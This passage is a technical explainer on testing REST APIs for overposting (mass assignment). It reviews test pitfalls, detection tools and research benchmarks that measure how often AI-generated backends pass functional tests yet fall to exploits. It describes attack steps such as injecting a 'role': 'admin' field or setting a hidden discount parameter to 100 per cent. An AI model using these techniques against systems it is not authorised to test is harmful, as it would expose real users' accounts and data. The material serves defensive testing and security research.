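A wrong field name in the test is harder to notice. Many applications spell a field one way in JSON and another in the database, so the handler may expect `emailVerified` and store it as `email_verified`. A test that sends `email_verified` then passes even though an attacker can set the field by sending `emailVerified`. Reading the column from the database confirms that the column exists, but not that the test sent the name the handler expects.

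The value can also be wrong. A developer may write `"administrator"` where the application uses `"admin"`, and the database may reject the unknown word. The assertion `before[field] != value` rules out a value that matches the stored one, but a request that creates a record has no earlier value to compare, and the tester may not know the application's default.

Finally, a test that reads only the response misses a field that the handler stores but doesn't return, such as `role` in the profile example. Some commercial scanners have this limitation. According to its documentation, Escape's mass assignment scanner needs the application to return JSON responses that the scanner can compare after submitting the additional fields.

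The developer can find most of these mistakes by making the allowlist condition always true, as a mutation testing tool would, and running the five tests, which should all fail. If the test for `email_verified` still passes, it probably uses the wrong field name or value.

### Failing on a safe handler

The test can also fail when nothing is wrong, because applications change some protected fields themselves. For instance, a test might send a new address along with `"role": "admin"` and require every protected column to stay the same. That test fails on the complete profile handler, which resets `email_verified`. Y-Security also lists internal properties, such as `created_at` and `updated_at`, as sensitive fields that only the application should set. A correct handler changes `updated_at` on every save, so a test that requires it to stay the same always fails.

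An alternative is to check whether the client's value reached the record. *Validating HTTP Semantics in REST APIs With Constructed Call Sequence Scenarios* (2026) uses such a check to look for requests that changed a record even though the server refused them. It compares three values of each field: the value before the request, the value in the request and the value afterwards. If the later value equals the requested one and differs from the earlier one, the server wrongly applied the change. A tester can use the same comparison for extra fields, but it makes different mistakes from the simpler requirement that the field stay the same:

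| Field | Before | Sent | After | Real fault? | "Must not change" | "Must not take the sent value" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `role` | member | admin | admin | Yes | Fails | Fails |
| `updated_at` | yesterday | 1 Jan 2001 | today | No | Fails wrongly | Passes |
| `credit_balance` | 0 | 999.999 | 1000.00 | Yes | Fails | Passes wrongly |
| `email_verified`, with a new address | true | false | false | No | Fails wrongly | Fails wrongly |

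In the third row, the database rounded the client's number to two decimal places, so the stored value isn't exactly the one sent. Both checks give the wrong result in the fourth row because the application's own rule produces the value the client asked for. The easiest solution is to leave the email address unchanged and start from an unconfirmed account, as the five tests do. If the test has to change the address, the tester can instead compare runs with and without the extra field.

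For `role`, `tenant_id` and `credit_balance`, which no profile update should change, the stricter requirement is better.

### Rejecting or ignoring the field

A safe handler can either refuse a request that has an extra field, or drop the field and save the rest. HTTP status codes from 200 to 299 (2xx) mean success, 4xx codes mean a client error, and 5xx codes mean a server error. A handler that refuses the request returns a 4xx code, usually 400, while one that drops the field returns 200.

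In *Automated Black-box Testing of Mass Assignment Vulnerabilities in RESTful APIs*, Corradini, Pasqua and Ceccato favour rejecting requests that contain undocumented fields. They argue that such a request violates the API's specification, so accepting it is a defect even if the field has no effect. Rejection also helps developers notice their own mistakes. If a developer misspells `display_name` as `dispaly_name` and the handler ignores unknown fields, the developer gets a success code but the name doesn't change.

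Google's *Field behavior documentation*, part of its API design rules, requires the server to clear any value a client sends for a field that only the server may set, without returning an error. This suits the many clients that fetch a whole record, change one field and send everything back. The record includes `role` because the server put it there, so a handler that rejected the field would break a client that never tried to change the role.

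Developers of SCIM, a standard for exchanging user accounts between systems, had the same disagreement on their mailing list in *Sending read-only attributes in Update (PUT) request* (2012). One participant worried that a client might believe an ignored change had succeeded. Jeremy Palenchar replied that errors would make clients harder to write, because clients would have to distinguish real mistakes from harmless read-only attributes. The published standard contains both behaviours. Its rule is that servers ignore read-only attributes in a PUT request, which replaces a whole record. But its sample error, reproduced in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2024) with a missing comma corrected, is a 400 response to a PUT request because the attribute `id` is read-only.

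Google uses a compromise for fields that can't change after a record is created. The server should ignore the field if its value matches the stored one and return an error if it differs. For `role`, this would let the fetch-and-return program work and still tell user 42 that they aren't allowed to become an administrator. It seems the best choice for most protected fields, although the handler has to compare values. A handler that rejects protected fields should return the same error for them as for made-up ones. Otherwise, an attacker can discover column names by guessing.

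Both policies can be safe, so the status code doesn't reveal whether the handler is vulnerable:

| Response | Role unchanged | Role changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2xx | Safe handler that ignores the field | Vulnerable handler |
| 4xx | Safe handler that rejects the field | Vulnerable handler that saved the role before refusing |

The bottom-right case can happen when a handler saves each field as it goes and stops at the first invalid one. If the body contains a valid `role` followed by a malformed email address, the server returns an error after storing the role. *Validating HTTP Semantics in REST APIs With Constructed Call Sequence Scenarios* treats any such side effect as a fault, because the HTTP standard doesn't allow a refused update to change the record. The method detects these faults by reading the record before and after the refused request and comparing the results.

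Endava's *Mass Assignment Fuzzer* is an example of a tool that relies on the status code. A fuzzer is a program that automatically sends many unusual requests. This one, part of the API testing tool CATS, adds sensitive-looking fields one at a time. It expects a 4xx response and reports an error for any 2xx response, whether or not the added value appears in the response. In the running example, both handlers return 200 without mentioning `role`, so the fuzzer reports the same error for each. It would report nothing wrong with the handler that saves the role and then refuses the request. The fuzzer helps enforce a policy of rejection, but a tester still has to read the record to find out whether user 42 became an administrator.

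### Looking for candidate fields

An application's developers can look up its columns, but an outside tester has to discover them. The OWASP chapter that Y-Security reproduces recommends looking for field names in web pages, scripts and API responses, or trying common ones such as `is_admin` and `role`.

Error messages can also hint that a server accepts fields it should refuse. Some web forms give their inputs names like `user[name]`, which suggests that the framework copies them into a `user` object. The chapter suggests adding a made-up attribute to such a request, because an application without an allowlist will probably fail with a 500 error when it can't find the attribute. In PortSwigger's training exercise *Exploiting a mass assignment vulnerability*, the student adds a `chosen_discount` parameter to an order for a jacket and sees no error. Changing its value to the letter "x" produces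 an error because the value isn't a number, which suggests that the server is processing the parameter. The student then sets the discount to 100 per cent and gets the jacket free, which proves that the server uses the submitted value. The error alone doesn't prove this, because a server might check a field's type and then drop the field.

### RestTestGen's search for read-only fields

Corradini and colleagues automated the whole process in 2023, from finding a candidate field to confirming that a client can set it. They built their method into RestTestGen, an existing open-source tool for testing APIs. It needs an OpenAPI specification and permission to send requests, but not the application's source code. An OpenAPI specification is a file in a standard format that lists an API's operations and the fields each one accepts and returns.

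The method assumes that a field is read-only if clients can see it but no documented operation lets them set it. The tool first labels each operation by its HTTP method. POST creates a record, GET reads one or more, PUT and PATCH update, and DELETE deletes. It then has to work out which operations deal with the same kind of record, because developers don't always give related operations similar addresses. It reduces each field name to its stem and describes each operation by which of the names it uses. For VAmPI, a deliberately vulnerable API for a library, two operations look like this:

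| Operation | `admin` | `email` | `password` | `username` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register a new user | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| List all users | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A clustering algorithm groups operations with similar rows. Within each group, the tool selects every field that a read operation returns but no create or update operation accepts. In this example, it selects `admin`.

Next, the tool tries to set the field by using one of two sequences of requests. The create-injection sequence adds the field while creating a record, then reads the record back:

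```text
create + extra field  ->  read
```

The update-injection sequence creates an ordinary record, checks that it exists, adds the field to an update and reads the record again:

```text
create  ->  read  ->  update + extra field  ->  read
```

Either sequence can end by deleting the record and confirming that it's gone. The tool fills in the other fields with examples from the specification or with random values in the right format. If the server refuses a request, the tool tries again with different values, up to 12 times for each operation in the experiments.

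The oracle requires every request in the sequence to concern the same record, and it compares the injected value with the value read back. A match isn't enough, because the application may have set the same value itself. If the tool registers a user with `"admin": false` and reads back `false`, the server either stored the client's value or dropped the field and used its default. The tool therefore repeats the attack with a different value and reports a vulnerability only if it reads back the injected value both times. At least one of the two values must differ from the default, so the tool doesn't need to know a new record's starting value.

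Corradini and colleagues tested the tool on five open-source APIs with 47 operations and 10 vulnerabilities in total. VAmPI already had one vulnerability and an API named OWASP had four. The other three had none, so the researchers added five. They also made a safe version of every API and ran the tool ten times on each version.

| API | Vulnerabilities | Origin | Average found per run |
|---|---|---|---|
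| VAmPI | 1 | Already present | 1.0 |
| OWASP | 4 | Already present | 3.6 |
| Toggle | 2 | Added | 2.0 |
| Bookstore | 1 | Added | 1.0 |
| CRUD | 2 | Added | 2.0 |

The tool raised no false alarms on either version. It found every vulnerability in all but one run, on OWASP, where it completed only two of eight sequences. The average of 3.6 implies that it missed all four vulnerabilities in that run. Over ten runs, it made 96 of 100 possible detections.

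These results support the oracle more strongly than the method of finding candidates. To add a vulnerability, the researchers created a new field, let a write operation set it, and listed it in the specification as returned by a read operation. Every added field therefore matched the pattern the tool looks for. Beforehand, a team had also checked all five specifications against the source code and corrected them. Real APIs often have incomplete specifications, and Corradini and colleagues rejected many candidates from GitHub partly for that reason.

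They also ran the first stage on the specifications of ten Google services, including Gmail and YouTube. It examined 454 operations in 37.2 seconds and found 981 read-only fields. For ethical reasons, they sent no attacks to these services, so the 981 fields are places to test, not confirmed vulnerabilities.

The rule works well for fields that no client should set, but it can miss fields that only some clients should set. In the running example, suppose the API returns `credit_balance` on an account page and no operation accepts it. The tool would select that field for testing. But the administrator's page accepts `role`, the field that makes a member an administrator. If the tool groups that page with the profile page, it will classify `role` as writable by clients and won't test it.

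### LightMass

Mazidi, Corradini and Ghafari (2024) proposed a lighter method, LightMass, which examines only the specification and leaves the attack to a person. Instead of clustering all the operations, it measures how similar a read operation is to a write operation:

```text
similarity = attributes in common / all attributes
```

In the task management example, the write operation accepts `title` and `assignee`, and the read operation returns both of these and `status`. They share two of three attributes, so their similarity is 2/3, which is above LightMass's 50% threshold. LightMass therefore treats the two operations as dealing with the same kind of record and flags `status` as an attribute that a client might be able to set through the write operation.

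The more protected attributes a record has, the less its read and write operations resemble each other, so their similarity can fall below the threshold. If the read operation returned three more server-controlled attributes, for example, the similarity would drop to 2/6, and LightMass would no longer link the two operations.

Mazidi and colleagues applied LightMass to 100 APIs and flagged 25 with potentially vulnerable operations. They confirmed nine vulnerable operations in six of those APIs and found one false alarm, the attribute `owner` in VAmPI. Most of the other 19 remain unconfirmed, so the study doesn't establish how common overposting is. It does show that a quick comparison of fields can find real cases, including some that nobody planted for the experiment.

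### What EvoMaster checks instead

A tool can test authorization thoroughly without testing for overposting. EvoMaster is an open-source API fuzzer that companies including Volkswagen use. In *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks*, Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2026) added nine security oracles to it and tried them on 52 APIs. Several of the oracles use the status codes 401 (the client has not logged in), 403 (the user lacks permission) and 404 (the record doesn't exist).

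| Oracle | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Unrecognised authentication | A valid login gets a 401 |
| Existence leakage | A mixture of 403 and 404 reveals which records exist |
| Missed authorization check | A user may not delete a record but may overwrite it, or the reverse |
| Anonymous modification | Someone without a login can change or delete a record |
| Ignored anonymous access | The server refuses some users but accepts a request with no login |
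| Leaked stack trace | An error message exposes details of the code |
| Hidden endpoint | An operation works although the specification omits it |
| SQL injection | A database command in the input delays the response |
| Cross-site scripting | A script in the input comes back unaltered |

Sahin and colleagues mention overposting as a common vulnerability, but it isn't among the nine, and they refer to the RestTestGen extension as the tool that detects it. Their own authorization oracles check whether a user may perform an operation on a record. User 42 has a valid login and may edit row 42, so a 200 response passes these oracles' checks.

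The third oracle could raise an alarm for the wrong reason. Suppose members may edit their accounts but only administrators may delete them. User 42 would get a 403 for a deletion and a 200 for an edit, which is the pattern the oracle flags. EvoMaster would report both the vulnerable handler and the allowlist handler, for a reason unrelated to `role`. Sahin and colleagues accept some false alarms from this oracle because it can expose serious flaws.

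### Fields that the specification omits

RestTestGen and LightMass both miss a protected field that is absent from the specification. Corradini and colleagues acknowledge that a client may be able to set internal fields that never appear in any request or response, and that their method can't detect this. EvoMaster also takes its list of inputs from the specification, and its search for hidden endpoints covers undocumented operations but not undocumented fields.

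A specification that lists too many fields as inputs causes the same problem. If `role` appears as an ordinary input, RestTestGen doesn't identify it as read-only and doesn't test it.

CATS partly avoids the problem by trying a fixed list of field names, including `role`, `isAdmin`, `balance`, `ownerId` and `tenantId`, so it can find an undocumented `role`. But those names would miss `credit_balance` and `tenant_id` in the `users` table because the spelling differs. CATS also skips any name the specification already lists, and it adds fields only at the top level of the body, so it would not try `preferences.beta_access`.

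A team that tests its own application can avoid guessing by reading the column names from the database:

```python
EDITABLE_BY_MEMBER = {"display_name", "bio", "email"}

def test_every_protected_column_has_a_test():
    protected = set(column_names("users")) - EDITABLE_BY_MEMBER
    assert protected == set(FORBIDDEN)
```

This test compares the table's columns with the list used by the five extra-field tests. When someone adds an `account_type` column, the test fails until a developer either declares the column editable or supplies a forbidden value for it. The test keeps its own list of editable fields instead of importing the handler's allowlist. If it imported an allowlist that wrongly contained `role`, it would treat `role` as editable too.

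## How often AI-written backends work but can be attacked

Several research groups have run both functional tests and attacks on code written by AI models. In each of their benchmarks, many programs pass the functional tests but fail to withstand the attacks. None of these benchmarks lists overposting among the weaknesses it covers, so the direct evidence that models write code with this flaw comes from a smaller study in which a person tried to break the generated code by hand.

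### BaxBench

BaxBench (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) is the benchmark closest to the profile example. It tests language models on writing whole backends, meaning the server side of a web application. Its 28 scenarios include a calculator, a forum, a shopping cart and a service that registers users. Models must implement each scenario in 14 frameworks, such as Django, Rails and FastAPI, which makes 392 tasks. The prompt describes the required operations in an OpenAPI specification.

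The researchers run each backend in an isolated container. Functional tests send it valid and invalid requests and check how it handles them. For every scenario, security experts also wrote exploits, which are programs that attempt a particular attack and report whether it worked. Some exploits use only the API, as an outside attacker would. Others inspect what the backend leaves behind, for instance by searching its database for unencrypted passwords.

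Each model gets two scores:

```text
pass@1     = programs that pass every functional test / all programs
sec_pass@1 = programs that also withstand every exploit / all programs
```

If six of a model's ten backends work, and three of those six also withstand the exploits, the model scores 60% for function and 30% for security. A backend that doesn't work never counts as secure, because otherwise a program that does nothing could pass the security test. A successful exploit proves that a backend is vulnerable, but a backend that withstands every exploit may still have a flaw that none of them tried. The security score is therefore an upper limit on the share of backends that both work and are secure.

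The calculator shows how a program can work and still be open to attack. The easiest way to write it in Python is to pass the user's text to `eval`, a function that runs text as code. This gives the right answer for `1 + 2*3`, but it also runs any command that an attacker sends. A safe calculator reads the expression itself and allows only arithmetic. Like the two profile handlers, the two calculators give the same results on ordinary input. Of the generated calculators that passed the functional tests, 46% let an attacker run code.

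In February 2025, two OpenAI models led the results: o1 had the best functional score, at 60%, and o3-mini had the best combined score, at 35%. The exploits broke about half of the working programs. Those models are now long out of date.

von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOBAXBUILDER*, later ran BaxBench on newer models. The best, Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 2025, scored 81% on the functional tests and 60% on both. The rise from 35% to 60% is only a rough measure of progress, because the researchers left out attacks that exhaust a server's resources, which they considered unreliable, and corrected two faulty functional tests. Even so, the exploits broke about a quarter of this model's working programs, compared with half for the earlier models.

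### The same programs under more attacks

The same team used a language model to write 40 more scenarios, along with their functional tests and exploits. They call the result AutoBaxBench and divide it by the number of operations in each scenario. Claude 4.5 Sonnet again did best:

| Scenarios | Average operations | Work | Work and withstand attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 1.9 | 81% | 60% |
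| AutoBaxBench, easy | 1 | 81% | 36% |
| AutoBaxBench, medium | 3 | 84% | 40% |
| AutoBaxBench, hard | 5 | 83% | 25% |
| AutoBaxBench, all | 2.9 | 83% | 36% |

The model's functional score hardly changes from row to row, so someone who ran only the functional tests would think the tasks were about equally easy for it. Attacks succeeded against 57% of its working programs on AutoBaxBench as a whole, and against 70% of those on the hard scenarios.

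The new exploits are stricter than the old ones, so the new scenarios aren't necessarily more dangerous. Von Arx and colleagues generated new exploits for the original BaxBench scenarios and ran them on programs they had already graded. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's combined score fell from 60% to 44%, while its functional score stayed at 81%. In a scenario about searching files, for example, the human experts had tested whether a user could reach files outside the permitted folder. The new exploits also tested whether a user could run an operating system command by putting it in the search text.

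The programs were the same, and only the list of attacks had grown. A score of 60% therefore means that 60% of the programs work and withstand the attacks on that list.

### Adding code to real projects

BaxBench tests models on writing small applications from scratch. Developers more often ask a coding agent, an AI model that edits files and runs commands over many steps, to add something to an existing project. Two benchmarks test this kind of work, using vulnerabilities that programmers wrote and later fixed. The researchers remove the affected code, describe what it should do without mentioning the vulnerability, and have an agent write it again. Functional tests then check whether the new code works, and security tests check whether it has the old vulnerability.

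The first of these, SusVibes, is named after vibe coding, in which people describe the software they want and accept an AI model's code with little review. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built its 186 tasks from 100 open-source Python projects. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the SWE-agent framework, wrote working code for 57% of the tasks, but wrote code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. Gemini 3 Pro, in the same framework, wrote working code for 37.1% and code that was both working and secure for 12.9%.

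Tasks that required changes to more files were harder to complete correctly and securely. When the original code was in one file, Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code 66.9% of the time and code that was both working and secure 15.4% of the time. When the original code was spread over more than two files, those rates were 30.3% and 3.0%.

The second benchmark has more recent results. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, chose 150 vulnerabilities in seven programming languages and made three tasks from each. In one the agent fills in missing functions, in another it rewrites whole files, and in the third it rebuilds a larger part of the project. Six models from 2026 attempted all 450 tasks:

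| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

Kimi-K3 had the highest functional score and the lowest combined score, so a team that chose a model by how often its code works could end up with the least secure of the six. The models were also inconsistent. Claude Fable 5 avoided only 12% of the vulnerabilities in all three versions of a task. Of the 150 vulnerabilities, 57 appeared in every model's code in every version.

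Both benchmarks use only tasks on which a human programmer had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured cases with large fixes in large projects. The results therefore measure how often an agent avoids a mistake that a person made in the same place. They don't show that three quarters of all AI-written code is vulnerable. BaxBench is a better guide to ordinary small backends because its researchers started with common applications and then looked for ways to attack them, although they chose applications with room for security flaws.

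### Telling the model to write secure code

The simplest remedy is to mention security in the prompt. Vero and colleagues compared three versions of each BaxBench prompt. The first had no security instructions. The second included a general reminder to follow best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. The third also included the names and descriptions of the weaknesses that the exploits would test. They call this an oracle prompt and consider it unrealistic, since a developer rarely knows every relevant weakness in advance.

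The general reminder clearly helped the three models that reasoned before answering but made little difference to the others. The oracle prompt gave every model its best combined score, although it generally reduced the number of working programs.

Naming a weakness in the prompt sometimes helped a lot. In a scenario about keeping a log, all the working programs written without a reminder failed to clean text before logging it, so an attacker could insert misleading entries. The share fell to 96% with the general reminder and 32% with the oracle prompt. But in a scenario about storing users' secrets, virtually every working program protected login credentials badly under all three prompts.

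Later models respond more to a general reminder. It raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's combined score on BaxBench from 60% to 70%. On the Last Secure Code Benchmark, Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code that is secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities:

| Model | Works and is secure, no reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
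| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The functional scores changed by about three percentage points or less. For three of the models, one sentence therefore prevented many vulnerabilities with almost no effect on functionality, which suggests that these models can often write the safer code but don't do it unprompted. Most tasks still ended without code that was both working and secure.

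SusVibes gives a less encouraging result for an older model, Claude 4 Sonnet. In the runs described above, the agents already had a light security reminder. When Zhao and colleagues also told Claude 4 Sonnet which class of weakness each task involved, its combined score rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. In another trial, the agent had to pick the relevant weaknesses from a list before coding. It picked seven per task on average, although most tasks involved just one, and still often missed the right one. Its combined score rose to 14.5%, but its functional score fell from 57% to 50%.

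### Weaknesses that depend on an unstated rule

Wu and colleagues grouped their results by what a programmer would have to do to prevent each weakness. The table combines all six models, without the reminder:

| Kind of weakness | Vulnerabilities | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3% |
| Paths and files | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection | 40 | 23.9% |
| Unsafe loading of stored objects | 7 | 19.0% |
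| Access control | 24 | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 14.6% |
| Requests to forbidden destinations | 7 | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 0.7% |

They explain the order by distinguishing local checks from policies. A programmer can see from a loop over a list that the list might be empty, and a careful one handles that case even without thinking about attackers. But nothing in a function shows which data a particular user is allowed to see. The programmer has to know the policy, and the task descriptions never mention it.

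One of their cases involves LocalAI, a program for running AI models, which can read a file from an address that the user supplies. The agent's instructions were to remove the prefix from the address, follow any links on the disk and read the file. GPT-5.6-Sol's code did this and passed all 12 functional tests, but it failed all 11 security tests because it would read any file on the server, including the list of system accounts. LocalAI's developers fixed this by checking that the file is inside the folder for models. None of the six AI models added that check.

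Overposting has features of both groups. Copying only named fields is a local habit that a model can learn from good code, but which fields to name depends on a policy.

The six models made 144 attempts at tasks involving information exposure, and only one attempt produced code that both worked and was secure. This result is relevant to overposting because OWASP's API3:2023 covers both overposting and returning too much data. However, it comes from only eight vulnerabilities, and the information exposure category covers more than database fields. The rate for overposting could be quite different, since developers can prevent it with a standard input class.

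### Whether agents repeat vulnerable code

If all the other handlers in a project save the whole request body, an agent may imitate them and write the profile handler the same way.

The Last Secure Code Benchmark offers some indirect evidence. An agent that fills in one missing function works within code structured around the vulnerable version, while an agent that rebuilds a larger part of the project can design that structure itself. Wu and colleagues suggest that the surrounding code makes the agent more likely to recreate the original flaw.

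Some models scored higher when they rebuilt part of the project than when they filled in functions. GPT-5.6-Sol's combined score rose from 20.0% to 30.7%, and Claude Fable 5's rose from 22.0% to 26.7%. The paper's own figures show a fall for three models, the largest from 22.7% to 16.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although the paper describes the score as flat or rising for every model. Larger tasks are harder to complete, which could hide a security benefit. On the 52 vulnerabilities for which all six models wrote working code in every version, four models were more secure on the larger task and two were less secure. The larger task therefore seems to improve security for GPT-5.6-Sol, whose score on those 52 rose from 23.1% to 42.3%, but it is doubtful that this holds for models in general.

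The benchmark can't separate the effect of nearby code from the effect of task size. A more direct test would give an agent two copies of the same project, one with allowlists in the neighbouring handlers and one without, and compare the handlers it writes.

Agents also reproduce flaws from their training data. Security experts on Wu's team examined 120 failed attempts, 20 for each model, and found that GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the project's published code, including the vulnerability. Claude Fable 5 produced the most word-for-word copies. The projects are mostly public, so the flawed versions were probably in the models' training data. This matters less for a private application, which has no published version to copy, though a model could still have learned to save whole request bodies in general.

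### Whether the benchmarks would notice overposting

The 13 classes of weakness that BaxBench covers do not include CWE-915. An exploit could still test for overposting under a broader label, such as improper access control (CWE-284), which BaxBench lists for seven scenarios, or incorrect authorization (CWE-863), which it lists for four. In the user registration scenario, for example, an exploit might add `"role": "admin"` to a new account.

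The paper prints the code of only one exploit, for the calculator, so it doesn't show whether any of the others adds a protected field. Its results suggest that several of the access control exploits don't add one. In the scenarios about searching files and extracting video frames, improper access control has the same failure rates as path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) under all three prompts. In the credit card scenario, it has the same rates as SQL injection. The most likely explanation is that a single exploit triggers both labels, and neither path traversal nor SQL injection involves an extra field.

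AutoBaxBench uses BaxBench's classes, so it has no CWE-915 label either. But a missing label doesn't prove that no exploit tests for overposting, because experts who reviewed a sample of the exploits agreed with the assigned class only 81% of the time.

The specifications in these benchmarks may also make overposting less likely. They list the input fields for each operation, and some forbid any others. For example, the specification for an AutoBaxBench scenario about generating small image badges contains the line `additionalProperties: false`. Claude 4 Sonnet turned this into the Pydantic setting that rejects undeclared fields. The badge service has no protected fields, but in the specification of a profile page, the same line would require the backend to reject an undeclared `role` field. A developer who asks for "a page where users can edit their profile" doesn't specify which fields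 the backend should accept.

The two benchmarks built from real vulnerabilities have similar gaps. The Last Secure Code Benchmark drew its public vulnerabilities only from classes on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, and its final 24 classes do not include CWE-915, the class for overposting. In seven of its access control tasks, a user can reach someone else's record by changing an identifier, but that flaw is API1, not overposting.

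SusVibes covers 79 classes, far more than the others, but it also omits CWE-915. It does include CWE-913, the broader class that contains CWE-915 in MITRE's catalogue. Zhao and colleagues group CWE-913 with miscellaneous weaknesses, so their results by category don't measure overposting separately.

An agent could therefore write the vulnerable profile handler and still count as secure if no exploit sends a protected field. The benchmark would then miss overposting just as a functional suite does, even though it includes security tests. So the scores above can't show how often models write overposting vulnerabilities, and a future rise in those scores wouldn't show that they had become rarer.

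### Mass assignment in generated APIs

*Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends* (Khan, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Turku, provides direct evidence. Khan asked GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write backends for five tasks: logging in, controlling access by role, uploading files, processing payments and handling webhooks (automatic messages from other services). Khan chose the tasks using developers' questions on Stack Overflow, code on GitHub and OWASP's lists of risks.

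Khan then scanned the code without running it (static scanning), sent automated requests to the running backends (dynamic scanning), and finally attacked backends by hand. The static scanners reported mainly configuration problems. The manual tests found mass assignment, operations that ran in an unsafe order, and ways to make the server send requests on an attacker's behalf.

Static scanners probably missed mass assignment because nothing in code like the profile handler's marks `role` as protected. But a person who sees a `role` column can guess its purpose and try to change it.

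In the thesis, code that built successfully also wasn't necessarily safer. DeepSeek V3.2 had a high rate of successful builds but wrote the most vulnerable code, including handlers that let users access other people's records. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most syntax errors, but its code tended to be safer and less functional. The thesis covered only three models and five tasks, so this pattern may not hold more widely. It also differs from the Last Secure Code Benchmark, where DeepSeek's newer model had the lowest functional score.

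Overposting appeared in code for ordinary tasks. No researcher planted the flaw or chose tasks where people had made the same mistake before. Five tasks are too few to establish how common it is, but they show that recent models sometimes write it and that a team relying on successful builds and static scans could easily miss it.

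## Whether models write these tests without being asked

Nobody seems to have published how often AI models include an extra-field test, or any other negative authorization test, in the suites they write. The closest studies measure things like how often coding agents write tests, which inputs models leave out, and how often agents look for security problems while they work. These studies suggest, but only indirectly, that models usually omit the extra field unless something in the code or the task points to it.

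### What studies of agents' tests have counted

Agents do write tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared accepted pull requests (sets of proposed code changes) from 391 Java projects. An agent was involved in 18,375 of them, and 95,759 showed no sign of one. Within the same project, and for changes of the same size, the odds that a pull request changed test code were 1.65 times higher if an agent took part. The tests that agents helped to add were also more likely to contain an oracle.

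Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, used text patterns to classify the strength of the oracles in 86,156 changes that five agents made to test files, mostly in the first half of 2025. A strong oracle, for example, compares a result with an expected value or checks for a particular error, while a weak one might check only that a result exists. They found weak oracles or none in 80.2% of the changes. That figure probably makes the tests look worse than they are, because a small edit may not include assertions already in the file. In newly created test files, the share with strong oracles ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Banik and colleagues had no human-written tests for comparison, so their results don't contradict those of Milanese and colleagues.

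Neither study can show whether an agent tested a protected field. The assertions `after["display_name"] == "Ana"` and `after["role"] == "member"` both count as strong because they compare a value with an expected one. Banik and colleagues acknowledge that an equality check may check the wrong property. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) counts pull requests with test files but doesn't separate types of test or assess how effective the tests are.

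*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant. The researchers examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and identified 1,293, about 4%, whose main purpose was security. Testing was among the agents' most frequent actions in this group. For example, one agent stripped newline characters from header values to prevent an attack and added unit tests for the change. But the researchers found these pull requests by searching titles and descriptions for words such as "vulnerability" and "authorization", then checking the purpose by hand. The results therefore describe agents that were already working on security. A pull request that only added a profile page would have been excluded, even if it included security tests.

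### Inputs that models leave out

The most detailed measurements of what models test come from BlindSpotEval, a method that Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*. They asked four models (GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.6-flash, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-Coder-30B) to write tests for 895 complex Java functions, using four prompting strategies:

- The model received the function's source code and basic information about the task.
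- It first planned which behaviours, inputs, branches and exceptions to test.
- It made a plan, wrote a test, then revised the test after seeing which small changes to the code it had failed to detect.
- It worked through Panta, a tool that uses code analysis and coverage to find untested paths.

This produced 4 × 4 × 895 = 14,320 generated tests, of which 10,329 ran successfully and went on to the main analysis.

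BlindSpotEval has a separate measure for each stage of a test. Boundary-value adequacy is the share of special input values that the test uses, such as zero and a negative number for a numeric parameter, or an empty string and null (no value) for a text parameter. For control-flow adequacy, which concerns the paths through the code, the researchers alter one branch, such as by emptying the block that handles an exception, and see whether the test fails. For oracle strength, which concerns the final check, they change a returned value or exception type and see whether an assertion detects it.

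| What the test should use or detect | Score |
|---|---|
| True and false as inputs | 93–94% |
| An empty input | 38.8% |
| A null input | 34.8% |
| A negative input | 23.8% |
| An emptied default branch | 31.2% |
| An emptied exception handler | 10.0% |
| A changed return value | 84.2% |
| A changed exception type | 62.5% |

The last two rows cover only results that the test reached. Tests that reached a return value usually checked it well, so the larger problem was choosing an input that would lead to an unusual result. An extra-field test depends on choosing such an input.

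A test for overposting must check the individual fields of a returned object, and the oracles were weak at this. Many tests confirmed that an object came back but didn't check its fields. When the researchers replaced the object's contents with default values, the tests detected only 53 of 163 changes.

Shi and colleagues found that models did best when the source code contained a hint about which input to test. If a function compared some text with a fixed word, the tests always tried a different word. Models did worst on null, negative and empty values, which often don't appear in the code. This suggests that a model would test for unwanted fields more often on the allowlist handler, whose condition contains such a hint, than on the vulnerable one. Complexity doesn't seem to explain the gaps, because models also covered negative and empty inputs poorly in a set of 700 simpler functions.

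The comparison with overposting has limits, because a model could score 100% on boundary values without ever sending `role`.

The scoring also assumes that the existing code is correct. If an assertion doesn't match the code's behavior, Shi and colleagues classify the test as having a wrong oracle and exclude it from the three measures. They would therefore exclude an extra-field test that correctly failed on the vulnerable handler.

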